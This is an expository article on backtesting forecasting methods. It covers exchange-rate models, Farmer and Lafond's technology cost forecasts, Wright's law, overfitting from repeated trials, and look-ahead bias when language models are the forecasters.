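# Backtesting and hindcasting: judging forecasting methods by past predictions

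## What a backtest is and how one is set up

A backtest tries a forecasting method on years that have already passed, because a forecast for 2040 can't be scored until 2040. The tester picks a past date, gives the method only what people knew on that date, and scores its forecasts against what happened afterwards. Climate scientists and oceanographers often call this a hindcast. Banks backtest their risk models, traders backtest their strategies, and economists have backtested theories of exchange rates for decades. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, ran a hindcast on the costs of 53 technologies. More recently, researchers have backtested trend lines for AI progress and language models that forecast news events.

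In a backtest, the method can use only information up to a past date, called the forecast origin. The horizon is the time from the origin to the date being forecast, so a forecast for 2015 that uses data up to 2010 has a horizon of five years.

### What other tests can show

A line drawn through thirty years of data will pass near most of the points because it was fitted to them. Data used in the fitting are in-sample, and data not used are out-of-sample. A good in-sample fit shows that a formula can describe a history. It is much weaker evidence that the formula can forecast, because a flexible enough formula will also describe the accidents of that history (overfitting). Farmer and Lafond think out-of-sample tests matter most when the model is a crude simplification, as they expect any model of technological progress to be. Diebold (2012) dissents in *Comparing Predictive Accuracy, Twenty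 Years Later*, arguing that economists who want to compare models rather than forecasts have simpler and more compelling ways to do it on the full sample. That is a fair point about choosing between theories, but it does not help someone who wants to know how far off the next forecast is likely to be.

Retrospective grading means scoring forecasts that were published at the time. In *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, Hausfather, Drake and colleagues (2020) graded 17 projections of global temperature, the oldest from 1970. Ten were consistent with the warming that followed. Some of the misses came from wrong guesses about future emissions rather than faults in the physics. When they compared warming per unit of forcing (the push that greenhouse gases and other factors give the climate), 14 of the 17 were consistent. They preferred published projections to hindcasts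 because modellers do not always tune a model independently of the history used to score its hindcast. However, retrospective grading is limited to the forecasts people happened to publish, and the methods behind them are often out of date. Nearly all of the climate models in this study are obsolete.

Live testing asks a forecaster questions about the future and scores the forecasts once the outcomes are known. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) runs such a test for language models, with 1,000 questions every two weeks, none of which has a known answer when the forecasts are submitted. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) calls this approach the "gold standard", since outcomes that have not happened yet cannot leak into the forecasts. The drawback is the delay, as some ForecastBench questions have a ten-year horizon, so a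 forecast made in 2024 may not get its final score until 2034.

A backtest lets a tester judge a method without waiting for new outcomes or relying on scarce old forecasts. In an afternoon, a tester can use a method invented last week to make forecasts as of each year since 1970. But the tester already knows how things turned out, and if any of that knowledge gets into the test, it will usually make the method look better than it is. This is called look-ahead bias.

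### The choices in setting one up

Tashman (2000) reviewed out-of-sample tests for the *International Journal of Forecasting* and complained that researchers had paid attention to error measures and to which series they tested, but had never formally analysed how to run the test. This made studies hard to replicate or compare.

The tester first specifies the method and the target. "Extend the trend" becomes a method only once the tester has said how many years of data to use, whether to average the yearly changes or fit a line, and whether to work with the cost or its logarithm. The target must be just as specific, including which figure will count as the outcome if a statistical agency later revises it. The tester should make all these choices before anyone sees a score, so that the scores don't influence them.

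The tester then chooses between a fixed origin and rolling origins. With a fixed origin, the tester cuts the series once, fits the method on the early part and forecasts the rest. Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir (2022), in *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists*, acknowledge that this is quick and leaves little room for leaks, which is why forecasting competitions use it. But it gives only one forecast per horizon for each series, and that forecast may be good or bad because of something unusual in the months after the cut. With rolling origins, the tester moves the cut forward one period at a time and forecasts again from each new cut. Tashman recommends using rolling origins, refitting the method at each one, and testing over several periods.

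The tester must also decide how much past data the method may use at each origin. An expanding window includes all observations up to the origin, and a rolling window includes only a fixed number of the most recent ones. Hewamalage and colleagues favour the expanding window for short series, where data are scarce, while a rolling window suits a process that changes over time, because old data may no longer reflect how it behaves. A longer window gives a steadier estimate of the trend but leaves fewer years to use as origins.

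The method then forecasts from each origin at every horizon of interest. The tester scores each horizon separately, because forecasting one year ahead and forecasting twenty years ahead are different tasks, and an average over both wouldn't show how well the method does at either. Longer horizons also leave fewer forecasts to score. A series of T yearly values, with a window of m yearly changes, allows T − m − h forecasts at a horizon of h years.

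The last choice is the baseline, a simple forecast that the method must beat to be credited with skill. The usual baseline is "no change", which takes the latest value as the forecast for every future date. If a series moves only by random shocks that add up over time (a random walk), no change is the best possible forecast, and as Hewamalage and colleagues point out, any method that appears to beat it has been lucky. No change is easy to beat on a series that has fallen steadily for decades. A fairer baseline for such a series is the random walk with drift, which adds a constant average step to each period's shock. Its forecast starts from the latest value and moves by that step each period.

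### Scores

For quantities such as costs, the scores here are based on the log error, ln(actual) − ln(forecast). A log error of 0.10 means that the outcome was about 10% above the forecast, and a forecast that is half the true value gets an error of the same size (0.69) as one that is double. Because the log error measures proportional misses, errors are comparable between a chemical that costs cents and a machine that costs millions. To combine many errors, the tester squares them, takes the average and then the square root. This gives the root mean squared error (RMSE), which gives large misses disproportionate weight. The tester can also average the errors with their signs kept, to see whether the forecasts tend to be too high or too low.

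The usual score for probability forecasts is the Brier score, (f − o)², where f is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The tester averages it over all questions, and lower is better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not. Someone who answers 50% to everything gets exactly 0.25, so 0.25 is a natural baseline. A forecaster who believes the true probability is p can expect a score of p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² from stating f. This is smallest when f equals p, so forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they believe.

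Many forecasts are given as ranges, and a backtest checks these by counting how often the outcomes fall inside them. About 80% of outcomes should fall inside 80% ranges. If only half do, the forecaster is overconfident. The count is not enough on its own, because very wide ranges contain nearly every outcome but give the reader no useful information.

### A worked example

An invented product costs 100, 80, 66, 50, 42, 40, 30 and 24 in years 1 to 8. The method averages the last three yearly changes in the logarithm of the cost and extends that average forward. The first possible origin is year 4. The cost halved over the previous three years, a log change of −0.693, or −0.231 a year (a fall of about 21%). The forecast for year 5 is therefore 50 × e^(−0.231), or 39.7. The actual cost was 42, a log error of +0.06. Moving the origin forward a year at a time gives, in all, four forecasts one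 year ahead and three forecasts two years ahead.

| Origin | Horizon | Forecast | Actual | Log error, trend | Log error, no change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 4 | 1 year | 39.7 | 42 | +0.06 | −0.17 |
| Year 5 | 1 year | 33.9 | 40 | +0.17 | −0.05 |
| Year 6 | 1 year | 33.9 | 30 | −0.12 | −0.29 |
| Year 7 | 1 year | 25.3 | 24 | −0.05 | −0.22 |
| **RMSE** | **1 year** | | | **0.11** | **0.20** |
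| Year 4 | 2 years | 31.5 | 40 | +0.24 | −0.22 |
| Year 5 | 2 years | 27.3 | 30 | +0.09 | −0.34 |
| Year 6 | 2 years | 28.6 | 24 | −0.18 | −0.51 |
| **RMSE** | **2 years** | | | **0.18** | **0.38** |

The trend method's error is roughly half that of the no-change method at both horizons. But the cost barely moved in the year after year 5, so the no-change forecast from that origin was far closer. A tester who had looked only one year ahead from year 5 would have concluded that the no-change method was better. The trend method's errors are sometimes positive and sometimes negative, while the no-change method's errors are all negative because it always overestimates a falling cost.

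An expanding window would have had an RMSE of 0.10 at one year instead of 0.11, a difference too small to matter with only four forecasts. The gap between in-sample and out-of-sample error is larger. A single average change fitted to all eight years has a lower RMSE, 0.09, over the same four one-year steps because the fit has already used the changes it is scored on.

Ranges do worse. Suppose the forecaster had added and subtracted the standard deviation of the three fitted changes from each one-year forecast, and expected the resulting range to contain the outcome two times in three. It would have contained one outcome in four. This is a tiny sample, but Farmer and Lafond cite several studies in which ranges built from in-sample errors were also too narrow.

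The three two-year forecasts are also not fully independent, because they overlap. The forecast from year 4 covers the changes of years 5 and 6, and the forecast from year 5 covers those of years 6 and 7, so the stall in year 6 raised both errors. Only the forecasts from years 4 and 6 cover separate periods, so the table has closer to two independent trials than three. With a ten-year horizon and yearly origins, neighbouring forecasts share nine of their ten years, and a backtest can include hundreds of forecasts that cover only a handful of separate episodes.

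### The classic case: exchange rates

Economics' best-known backtest went badly for the models in it. Meese and Rogoff (1983), in *Empirical Exchange Rate Models of the Seventies*, took three leading models, which explained exchange rates by money supplies, incomes, interest rates, expected inflation and, in one model, trade balances. All of them fitted past data reasonably well. Meese and Rogoff had monthly figures from March 1973 to June 1981 for the dollar against the mark, the pound, the yen and a basket of currencies. They fitted each model on the data up to November 1976, forecast one, three, six and twelve months ahead, added December's figures, refitted, and went on like this to the end. (They call these "rolling regressions", but the window expands.)

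Meese and Rogoff also deliberately broke the basic rule of a backtest, in the models' favour, by using the actual later values of inputs such as money supplies and interest rates. The models would otherwise have needed forecasts of these inputs, and bad ones could have made a good model inaccurate. Even with the actual values, none of the three models had a lower RMSE than a forecast of no change at any horizon in the main comparison. In one variant, which used price levels in place of money supplies, the models' errors for the mark a year ahead were between 15 and 18 percent, compared with 13 percent for the no-change forecast.

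Extending the trend did not generally help either. A random walk with drift, the kind of forecast that halved the error in the invented series, was slightly better than a no-change forecast for the pound at six and twelve months but much worse for the yen and the basket. The no-change forecast was still inaccurate, missing the yen by 18 percent at twelve months. Some variants of the models beat it for one currency at one horizon, which is not surprising given how many Meese and Rogoff tried. The overall result held when they started the forecasts two years later or stopped them in November 1980.

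They were limited in what they could say about statistical significance, because the formal test they considered needed forecasts that didn't overlap. Their follow-up, *Was it Real?*, introduced a test that allows for overlap and found that the dollar models did "somewhat less badly" in the Reagan years. The 1983 result has not held for every later model. Ince, Molodtsova and Papell list several later papers in which models built on the Taylor rule, a formula that ties a central bank's interest rate to inflation and output, predicted exchange rates out of sample better than a random walk.

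## Farmer and Lafond's test of cost trends in 53 technologies

Unlike the exchange rates Meese and Rogoff studied, the costs of many technologies follow trends that a forecaster could extend, and some of these trends have lasted for decades. Solar modules cost about $1,910 per watt in 1956 (in 2013 dollars) and $0.82 in 2013, and since 1980 the price has fallen by about 10% a year. Coal, by contrast, costs about the same as it did in 1890, after adjusting for inflation. Farmer and Lafond wanted to know how much a forecaster can trust a trend like solar's, and above all how wide the range around such a forecast should be.

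Farmer and Lafond's forecasting rule is a general version of Moore's law. Gordon Moore of Intel predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years. In the general version, the cost of a technology falls by a roughly constant percentage each year, and the percentage differs between technologies. In the paper's data, transistors got cheaper by about 39% a year and acrylic fibre by about 10%.

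### The model

Farmer and Lafond treat the logarithm of cost, y, as a random walk with drift:

y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t)

The drift μ is the average yearly change, which is negative when costs are falling. The shock n(t) is random, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation K, called the volatility. For solar modules, Farmer and Lafond estimated a drift of −0.10 and a volatility of 0.15, so a typical year's shock is larger in size than the average yearly change.

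Most earlier researchers had instead fitted a straight line to the logarithm of cost. In that model a shock lasts only one year, and the best forecast for next year is back on the line. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) fitted such a line to the cost of solar electricity up to 2009. Costs had recently risen above the line because materials had become more expensive, so they forecast a sharp drop the next year.

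In a random walk, shocks are permanent. If a shortage raises the price by 15%, every later price is 15% higher than it would have been. Forecasts therefore get less certain further into the future, even for someone who knows the drift exactly. Farmer and Lafond found that the random walk gave more accurate forecasts on average than the straight line, especially at short horizons.

### The test

Farmer and Lafond started with 66 cost series, most from a database that Béla Nagy and collaborators had built at the Santa Fe Institute, and kept the 53 that showed a statistically significant improvement. Of these, 39 are chemicals and metals. The others include computer memory, wind turbines, black-and-white televisions, Japanese beer and DNA sequencing. Many series have only 15 or 20 yearly values.

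At each origin, Farmer and Lafond estimated the drift and volatility from a rolling window of the last five yearly changes (m = 5). They call five "admittedly very small", but a short window left more years to forecast. They then forecast every later year in the series. Repeating this from every feasible origin gave 8,212 forecasts, of which 6,391 were for 20 years ahead or less.

Ordinary significance tests are unreliable for overlapping forecasts like these, so Farmer and Lafond simulated many copies of the whole dataset. Each copy had 53 series with the same lengths, drifts and volatilities as the real ones, but with shocks drawn at random from the model. They ran the same backtest on each copy, including the overlaps. If the real errors lay outside the spread of the simulated ones, the model was wrong.

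### How large the errors should be

If the model is right, a forecast made τ years ahead has two sources of error. The τ future shocks add up and contribute τK² to the expected squared error. The forecaster's estimate of the drift is also slightly wrong, because it is an average of m noisy changes and so has a variance of K²/m. That error repeats every year, so after τ years it contributes τ²K²/m.

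Farmer and Lafond divided each error by the estimated volatility, so that they could pool steady technologies with erratic ones. The expected value of the squared result is:

(m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

The fraction at the front corrects for the volatility also being an estimate. With only five changes, the estimated volatility is sometimes too small by chance, and dividing by it makes an error look huge. The fraction is 2 when m = 5 but only 1.07 when m = 33.

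| Horizon | From future shocks (τ) | From the drift estimate (τ²/m), m = 5 | Expected normalized squared error, m = 5 | Same, m = 33 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1 | 0.2 | 2.4 | 1.1 |
| 10 years | 10 | 20 | 60 | 13.9 |
| 20 years | 20 | 80 | 200 | 34.3 |

With a five-year window, error in the drift estimate is the larger source of forecast error at horizons beyond five years. Much of the inaccuracy at 20 years therefore comes from the short window rather than from erratic behavior in the technologies.

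### What they found

The real errors grew with the horizon as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large. Farmer and Lafond attribute the gap to autocorrelation, meaning that a year of unusually fast progress tends to be followed by another. They let each year's shock include a fraction θ of the previous year's. With θ = 0.63, the predicted errors matched the real ones at nearly every horizon up to 20 years. At one and two years, the predicted errors were visibly too low, though within the spread of the simulations. Some of this autocorrelation may arise because many of the data are yearly averages, and averaging a random walk makes its successive changes correlated.

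The formula also let them compare all the errors on one scale, by dividing each error by the size expected for its horizon and its technology's volatility. If the model is right, the scaled errors for every technology, from beer to hard disks, should follow the same Student t distribution, a bell curve with fatter tails than the normal curve. The errors roughly fitted this distribution. On three measures of the mismatch, 16% to 21% of the simulated datasets fitted worse than the real data, so the real mismatch was not unusual. With θ = 0.25 the figure was about 1% or less, and with no autocorrelation the fit was worse still.

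Farmer and Lafond found no significant tendency for forecasts up to 11 years ahead to be too high or too low. At longer horizons, costs tended to fall more slowly than forecast, but few series are long enough to provide much evidence of this. Longer windows reduced the errors about as much as the formula predicts, up to the 16 changes tested in the main analysis. This is reassuring, because old data would have been less useful if the underlying trends had often changed.

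### The solar forecast

Farmer and Lafond then forecast the price of solar modules from 2013, using all 33 yearly changes. The median forecast is $0.82 × e^(−0.10τ). The variance of the log price around it is K²A\*/(1 + θ²), where:

A\* = −2θ + (1 + 2(m − 1)θ/m + θ²)(τ + τ²/m)

For 2030, τ is 17. The median price is $0.15, a fall of 1.70 in the logarithm, and the standard deviation is 1.03. The price has about a 5% chance of being no lower than in 2013, since that would put it at least 1.65 standard deviations above the median.

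For 2024, the same formula gives a median of $0.27 and a 95% range from $0.06 to $1.28, in 2013 dollars. The top of the range is more than 20 times the bottom and about 50% above the 2013 price. A single outcome is only a weak test of a forecast this wide, so the pooled errors from other technologies matter a lot.

In the median forecast, solar's price falls to a third of its 2013 level by 2024. Farmer and Lafond compared solar with a hypothetical rival technology that starts at a third of solar's price and on average gets no cheaper. The chance that solar is cheaper than the rival reaches 50% after about 11 years, however volatile the rival's cost is.

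The 5% chance that solar modules would be no cheaper in 2030 depends heavily on θ. With no autocorrelation, it falls to about 1.3%. The forecast also relies on a window of 33 changes, whereas nearly all of the testing used five. Farmer and Lafond tried windows of up to 35 changes and got similar results, but only five technologies had enough data for the longest window.

### Weak points in the design

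Farmer and Lafond decided which series to keep by testing for improvement over the full sample. They dropped 13 series, including crude oil, sugar, petrol and US nuclear power, whose cost rose by about 13 log points a year. A forecaster at one of the origins would not have had the later data used in that test, so someone forecasting nuclear costs early on would not have known to leave them out.

This matters less if the model is right, because the expected error doesn't depend on the drift. A flat or rising series should be as predictable as a falling one with the same volatility. But the filter probably also removes technologies whose costs fell for a while and then rose again, and extending a trend does worst on those. Farmer and Lafond reply that their results are not sensitive to which data they include. They dropped about half the technologies at random, 10,000 times, and the errors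 grew in the same way. However, all those samples came from the 53 series that had already passed the filter. A better check would apply the significance test again at each forecast origin, using only the data available by then.

The count of 8,212 forecasts also makes the evidence look broader than it is. The number of forecasts from a series grows with roughly the square of its length, so the 79-year series for US milk supplies 2,701 of them, about a third of the total. At a horizon of exactly 20 years, only nine technologies remain, and 54 of the 121 forecasts are for milk. Farmer and Lafond say that giving each technology equal weight does not change the results qualitatively, but the results at long horizons still come from only a few technologies.

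Farmer and Lafond chose a θ of 0.63 because it made the predicted errors match the observed ones, so the match is partly in-sample. When they estimated θ from each cost series, leaving out eight where the estimate had clearly failed, the average was 0.27. They argue that fitting one parameter to more than 6,000 errors can't cause much overfitting, and that a single value might not have worked for all 20 horizons. Both points are fair, but the gap between 0.27 and 0.63 suggests that θ also compensates for other faults in the model, such as drifts that change over time. Farmer and Lafond also think that a single θ for all technologies is probably wrong.

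In a follow-up paper, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), Lafond, Bailey and colleagues instead used the direct average, which was 0.23 in their data. They report that in their closely related model, the value from matching the errors depended on the window and the longest horizon. Using 0.23 in the 2013 solar forecast lowers the estimated chance of no price fall by 2030 from 5% to 3%.

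Technologies were included in the database based on whether data were available. Farmer and Lafond point out that much of the data is poor (for example, television sets improved greatly between the first and last years of a series) and that cleaner data would probably make the forecasts more accurate. Cleaner data would reduce noise, but would not address the possibility that people mostly collect cost histories for products that have become cheaper. Lafond and colleagues say more directly that their own version of the dataset probably has "a strong sample bias" because it comes from published examples of falling costs.

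### Wright's law

The main alternative to Moore's law is Wright's law, which comes from Theodore Wright's 1936 study of aircraft. Under Wright's law, cost falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles. Lafond and colleagues estimate the drop for solar modules at 23%.

Nagy and colleagues backtested six rules on 62 technologies. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. A rule based on annual production did worse at short horizons. More complicated rules did not forecast better. One that combined Wright's law with Moore's law fitted past data well, but its out-of-sample errors were so large and erratic that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the comparison as a case of overfitting.

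Devendra Sahal explained in 1979 why the two laws might be hard to tell apart. If cumulative production grows at a steady exponential rate, a cost that falls with every doubling of production also falls at a steady rate over time. For solar, Lafond and colleagues estimated that the logarithm of cost falls by 0.38 for each unit rise in the logarithm of cumulative production. The logarithm of production had been rising by 0.318 a year. Multiplying these figures gives a fall of 0.121 a year in the logarithm of cost, the same as the drift they estimated from prices alone.

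Lafond and colleagues then tested random-walk versions of both laws on 51 technologies. They gave Wright's law the true later figures for production, much as Meese and Rogoff had given their exchange-rate models the true later inputs. Even with this help, its forecasts were only slightly better. Cumulative production is a running total, so it smooths out the ups and downs of annual output, and the actual figures told the model little that a steady growth rate would not have. (An earlier test by Stephan Alberth had found Wright's law vastly superior, but it measured horizons in doublings of production instead of years.)

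Moore's law therefore forecasts cost in a given year about as well as Wright's law, and it needs less information. The two laws give different forecasts when production departs from its trend. If a government doubles the rate at which it installs solar panels, Wright's law implies that prices will fall faster, while Moore's law implies that they will fall at the same rate. The backtests can't show which is right, because the data contain too few cases where production stopped growing exponentially. They also don't establish that production causes the fall in cost, since lower prices raise sales, which would produce the same correlation.

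Wright's law also requires forecasters to make more choices. *The structure of technological learning*, a study of equipment for making hydrogen from water, found that forecasters can defensibly count experience in different ways, for example by region or by variant of the technology. Their projections can then differ materially even if they assume the same percentage fall in cost per doubling of experience.

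### Experts against models

Many cost forecasts come from asking experts. Farmer and Lafond mention US nuclear power as a bad precedent, since forecasts of its costs were too low by a factor of about three for several decades. *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) systematically compared experts' forecasts for six energy technologies with the forecasts that Moore's law and Wright's law would have given from various past years, and checked both against actual costs in 2019.

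The models' ranges contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' ranges did, and their medians were closer to it. But both sets of forecasts underestimated progress in almost all the technologies. Meng and colleagues think the likely cause was a change across the whole energy sector, driven by policy and by social and market forces. If so, the misses are more like one error than several independent ones. In Farmer and Lafond's long-horizon forecasts, by contrast, progress was slower than expected, so a forecaster can't simply correct for a known bias.

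Experts may be more useful when asked about something other than cost. In *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies*, Sievert and colleagues (2024) had experts rate how complex a technology's design is and how much customizing it needs, then derived rates of cost decline from the ratings. For onshore wind and two kinds of solar power, the resulting cost ranges overlapped 83–100% with actual costs. The approach is mainly of interest for new technologies, which have no cost history to extend.

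### Forecasting production

Lafond (2025), in *Forecasting technological progress*, reviews a decade of work on these models by himself and others at Oxford's Institute for New Economic Thinking. The group has since worked on forecasting production, which is needed to predict costs with Wright's law. Farmer and Lafond had already suspected that production deviates from exponential growth more than cost does. Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues (2026), in *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion*, instead use S-curves, in which growth starts out exponential and later levels off. Their median forecast is that solar will supply about 85,000 terawatt-hours a year in 2050, roughly all the useful energy the world consumes today. The 90% range runs from 18,000 to 290,000, a factor of 16. If cumulative production were that uncertain, Wright's law would give a nearly threefold range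 in the price of a module, before adding the random shocks.

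## How a backtest overstates a method's accuracy

Overfitting by repeated trials occurs when a tester tries many rules and reports the best one, which will look accurate even if none of them works. A tester can try thousands of rules in an afternoon, whereas Farmer and Lafond tested one simple rule with a handful of settings. The other main fault, look-ahead bias, is especially hard to prevent when the forecaster is a language model, because its training data may describe the outcomes.

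### Trying many methods

*Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism* (Bailey, Borwein and colleagues, 2014) calculates how good the best of several worthless trading strategies will look. The measure is the Sharpe ratio, which is a strategy's average return in excess of a safe asset's, divided by the standard deviation of those excess returns and annualized. A worthless strategy has a true ratio of zero, but its measured ratio over one year varies by chance, roughly following a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. About 6% of worthless strategies will therefore score above 1.57. If a tester tries ten independent ones, there is about a 45% chance that at least one will.

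For N worthless strategies, the expected score of the best is approximately:

(1 − γ) × Z⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + γ × Z⁻¹(1 − 1/(eN))

Z⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p, γ is about 0.577 and e is about 2.718. For N = 10, the formula gives 0.423 × 1.28 + 0.577 × 1.79, or about 1.57. (The approximation is meant for large N, and the exact figure for ten is 1.54.) With more years of data, the expected best score is divided by the square root of the number of years, so five years reduce it to 0.70, but 45 variants are enough to raise it back to 1. A strategy with six on/off settings has 64 variants.

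Bailey and colleagues generated about four years of daily prices as a random walk, so there was no pattern to find, and searched for the best monthly trading rule. They varied the day of the trade, its direction, how long to hold the position and how large a loss to accept before getting out. The best of 8,800 combinations had a Sharpe ratio of 1.27. A significance test that ignored the search gave less than a 1% probability that the rule's true ratio was below zero.

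An overfitted strategy performs much worse on new data. In another of their simulations, the winning strategy's ratio averaged about 1.7 on the half of the data used to choose it and about zero on the other half. If gains tend to reverse, the winner's ratio can fall below zero afterwards, because the search tends to pick strategies that have just had an unusually good run.

Forecasters have the same freedom. For the invented product whose cost fell from 100 to 24, a tester could forecast by averaging the last one, two or three yearly changes, or all of them so far. The RMSEs one year ahead are 0.15, 0.13, 0.11 and 0.10, respectively. All four windows are defensible, and someone who sees only the 0.10 can't tell that the tester tried the others. Someone modeling AI timelines could search among curves in a similar way.

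Contests among forecasters can have the same effect without anyone searching on purpose. Paleka and colleagues describe language models forecasting US politics in 2025 from a date before the 2024 election. A model that treats one candidate's victory as certain will do very well if that candidate wins and badly if not. If many models enter, an overconfident one that guessed right may well rank first. Paleka and colleagues recommend testing on several separate periods, each with a different forecast origin, so that one lucky guess can't decide the result.

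The basic remedy is to record and report every variant tried, including the abandoned ones. Bailey and colleagues think that nobody can judge the risk of overfitting without knowing how many variants were tried. The count needs some interpretation because their formula assumes the variants are independent, and fifty nearly identical rules amount to far fewer than fifty independent trials.

The tester should also leave a final period of data untouched, choose one method using the earlier data, and score it once on the final period. Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2017), in *The Probability of Backtest Overfitting*, consider such hold-out tests unreliable for investment strategies. The 2014 paper gives two reasons: the test doesn't account for how many variants were tried before it, and outsiders can't be sure that a researcher who had all the data never looked at the final part. The first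 objection applies mainly when testers try again after a bad score, because earlier searching doesn't bias the result if they score a single method once. The second objection is harder to answer with old data. Bailey and colleagues praise Leinweber and Sisk, who presented a strategy at a conference and announced that they would publish its results on new data six months later.

### The case against splitting the data

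Inoue and Kilian (2002), in *In-Sample or Out-of-Sample Tests of Predictability*, object that splitting the data does not by itself prevent researchers from searching for a model that scores well. A researcher who has finished an out-of-sample test knows how the model scored and can try another before publishing. The published record has the same bias if several researchers each try a different predictor and only the significant results are published, even if none of them searched deliberately.

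They propose making the threshold for significance stricter as more predictors are tried. With the right thresholds, in-sample and out-of-sample tests are equally reliable when there is no real relationship. When there is one, the in-sample test is often more likely to detect it because it uses all the data. A predictor that fits well in-sample but fails out of sample may therefore be genuine, and the out-of-sample test too weak to detect it. Diebold also rejects the idea that simulated out-of-sample forecasts are a good way to guard against overfitting when comparing models.

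Inoue and Kilian are right that a split offers no protection if the tester keeps reusing it. The tester also needs to fix the date of the split in advance, since otherwise they could try several dates and report the most favourable result. But Inoue and Kilian ask whether a predictive relationship exists, which they distinguish from choosing the model that forecasts best. A real relationship can still produce poor forecasts if the forecaster has too little data to estimate it well. A backtest that refits the method at each origin, as Farmer and Lafond's did, includes that estimation error in the score.

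Stricter thresholds also depend on knowing how many variants people tried, perhaps across a whole profession, and nobody keeps that record. Testers don't need that number if they set aside a final period and score it only once. Splitting the data this way is usually worth the lost data for someone who wants to know how large the next errors will be. Economists have kept doing it. Hansen and Timmermann (2015) describe simulated real-time forecasts as the "most fertile ground" for the test of forecast accuracy that Diebold co-invented.

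### Later information in ordinary data

A database often contains figures that nobody had at the forecast origin. In 2002, Enron drastically changed its reported earnings for 1998–2001, and Paleka and colleagues note that many databases no longer show the original figures. A stock-picking rule backtested on such data would use the corrected earnings for trades in 2000, two years before Enron published them. Revised economic statistics cause the same problem. The remedy is to use data as they stood at each origin, which requires dated archive copies.

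Databases may also leave out firms that failed, which creates survivorship bias. Suppose 20 of 100 firms go bankrupt, wiping out their shareholders, while the other 80 gain 10%. Someone who invested equally in all 100 would lose 12%, but a database of survivors would show a 10% gain. Farmer and Lafond's choice of 53 technologies that had improved over the full sample carries a similar risk. To avoid this bias, the tester should include everything that existed at each forecast origin, whatever happened to it later.

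*Evaluating LLMs in Finance Requires Explicit Bias Consideration* (Kong, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 164 conference papers on language models in finance. Only 26.8% mentioned look-ahead bias, and two (1.2%) mentioned survivorship bias. A paper could have avoided a bias without mentioning it, but readers could not tell.

Testers can also introduce hindsight by writing the questions after the events. News reports mostly cover things that happened, so questions based on them tend to be about things that happened too. Paleka and colleagues cite a question in a dataset by Dai and colleagues about whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. Nobody would have thought to ask this beforehand. Paleka and colleagues estimate that over 90% of the questions in the dataset are this specific, though they admit that the judgment is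 subjective. Even weak classifiers could answer the dataset's yes-or-no questions with over 80% accuracy by using shortcuts in the questions. Questions that people asked at the time avoid this problem, but they can still give away their answers in another way.

### When the forecaster is a language model

A backtest run in 2025 might include a question from 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so the tester can already know the outcome only if it is "no". A model can therefore work out the answer without knowing anything about her health. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in a dataset by Halawi and colleagues, and at least 10% in one by Tao and colleagues, had answers that could be deduced this way. Testers can avoid the problem by keeping only questions that could have been settled either way by the time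 of the test.

Many forecasting systems also search the web, and search engines' date filters are unreliable. Pages change without getting a new date, and old articles appear beside new headlines and comments. Paleka and colleagues searched for Nihon Hidankyo, a Japanese organisation, with results limited to January–September 2024. One result was dated 14 January but highlighted the organisation's Nobel Peace Prize, which the Nobel committee announced that October.

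Even if every page is correctly dated, the ranking of search results can reveal what happened later. A search for "wuhan" among pages from before December 2018 prominently returned the city's Institute of Virology, which became world-famous only with the pandemic. Discarding pages that mention later events doesn't solve this. A frozen archive prevents later edits. Using a simple keyword search or a search model trained before the simulated forecast date avoids the ranking problem, but the results are somewhat worse.

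The model may also have information about the outcomes from its training. Testers therefore usually ask only about events after its stated training cutoff, but developers publish these dates as guidance and don't guarantee them. OpenAI gave October 2023 as the cutoff for an August 2024 version of GPT-4o. When Paleka and colleagues told the model that its cutoff was November, it gave the correct date of a Biden–Xi meeting on 15 November. They concede that this could have been a guess, since in October news outlets had discussed a possible visit. Leaving a gap of a few months after the stated cutoff is prudent, and using only events after the model's release is safer still, provided that the developer hasn't since updated the model or its standing instructions.

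In *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) devised a test for memorized outcomes. They gave Meta's Llama-3.3-70B only a company's name, ticker symbol and a date, and asked whether the share price rose or fell that day, with a third option for not recalling. For Kodak on 29 July 2020, the model gave "up" a probability of about 0.9999. Kodak's shares had risen sharply that day after news of a government loan to make drug ingredients.

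Across many companies, this recall dropped to almost nothing for dates just after the model's December 2023 cutoff. Gao and colleagues then had the model predict the next day's returns from news headlines. For headlines from before the cutoff, the link between prediction and return was about a third stronger when recall was one standard deviation higher. For headlines from after the cutoff, they found no significant effect. Part of the model's apparent skill on the earlier headlines was therefore probably memory.

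### Measuring the effect of leaked outcomes

A common check for leakage compares a model's scores on questions from before and after its training cutoff. If the model does better on the earlier ones, the tester suspects it memorized answers. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) showed that this check can signal leakage where there is none. Zhang and Stadie scored five leading models only on questions that resolved at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, so none of the answers could have been in the training data. They then split each model's questions into earlier and later halves. Four of the five did significantly better on the earlier half, by up to 0.061 in Brier score relative to human forecasters, and so would have failed the check.

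A model can score worse after its cutoff even without leakage, because it has more useful information about times close to the cutoff and that information gradually goes out of date. Leakage produces the same pattern. Suppose a model has a Brier score of 0.15 before its cutoff and 0.20 after it. Without leakage, its score on the earlier questions might still have been 0.15, or it might have been 0.20 or worse. Adding more questions would only measure the 0.15 more precisely. Zhang and Stadie prove that the forecasts and outcomes alone can't determine how much of the score is leakage. They also prove that equal scores before and after the cutoff don't show that a backtest is free of leakage.

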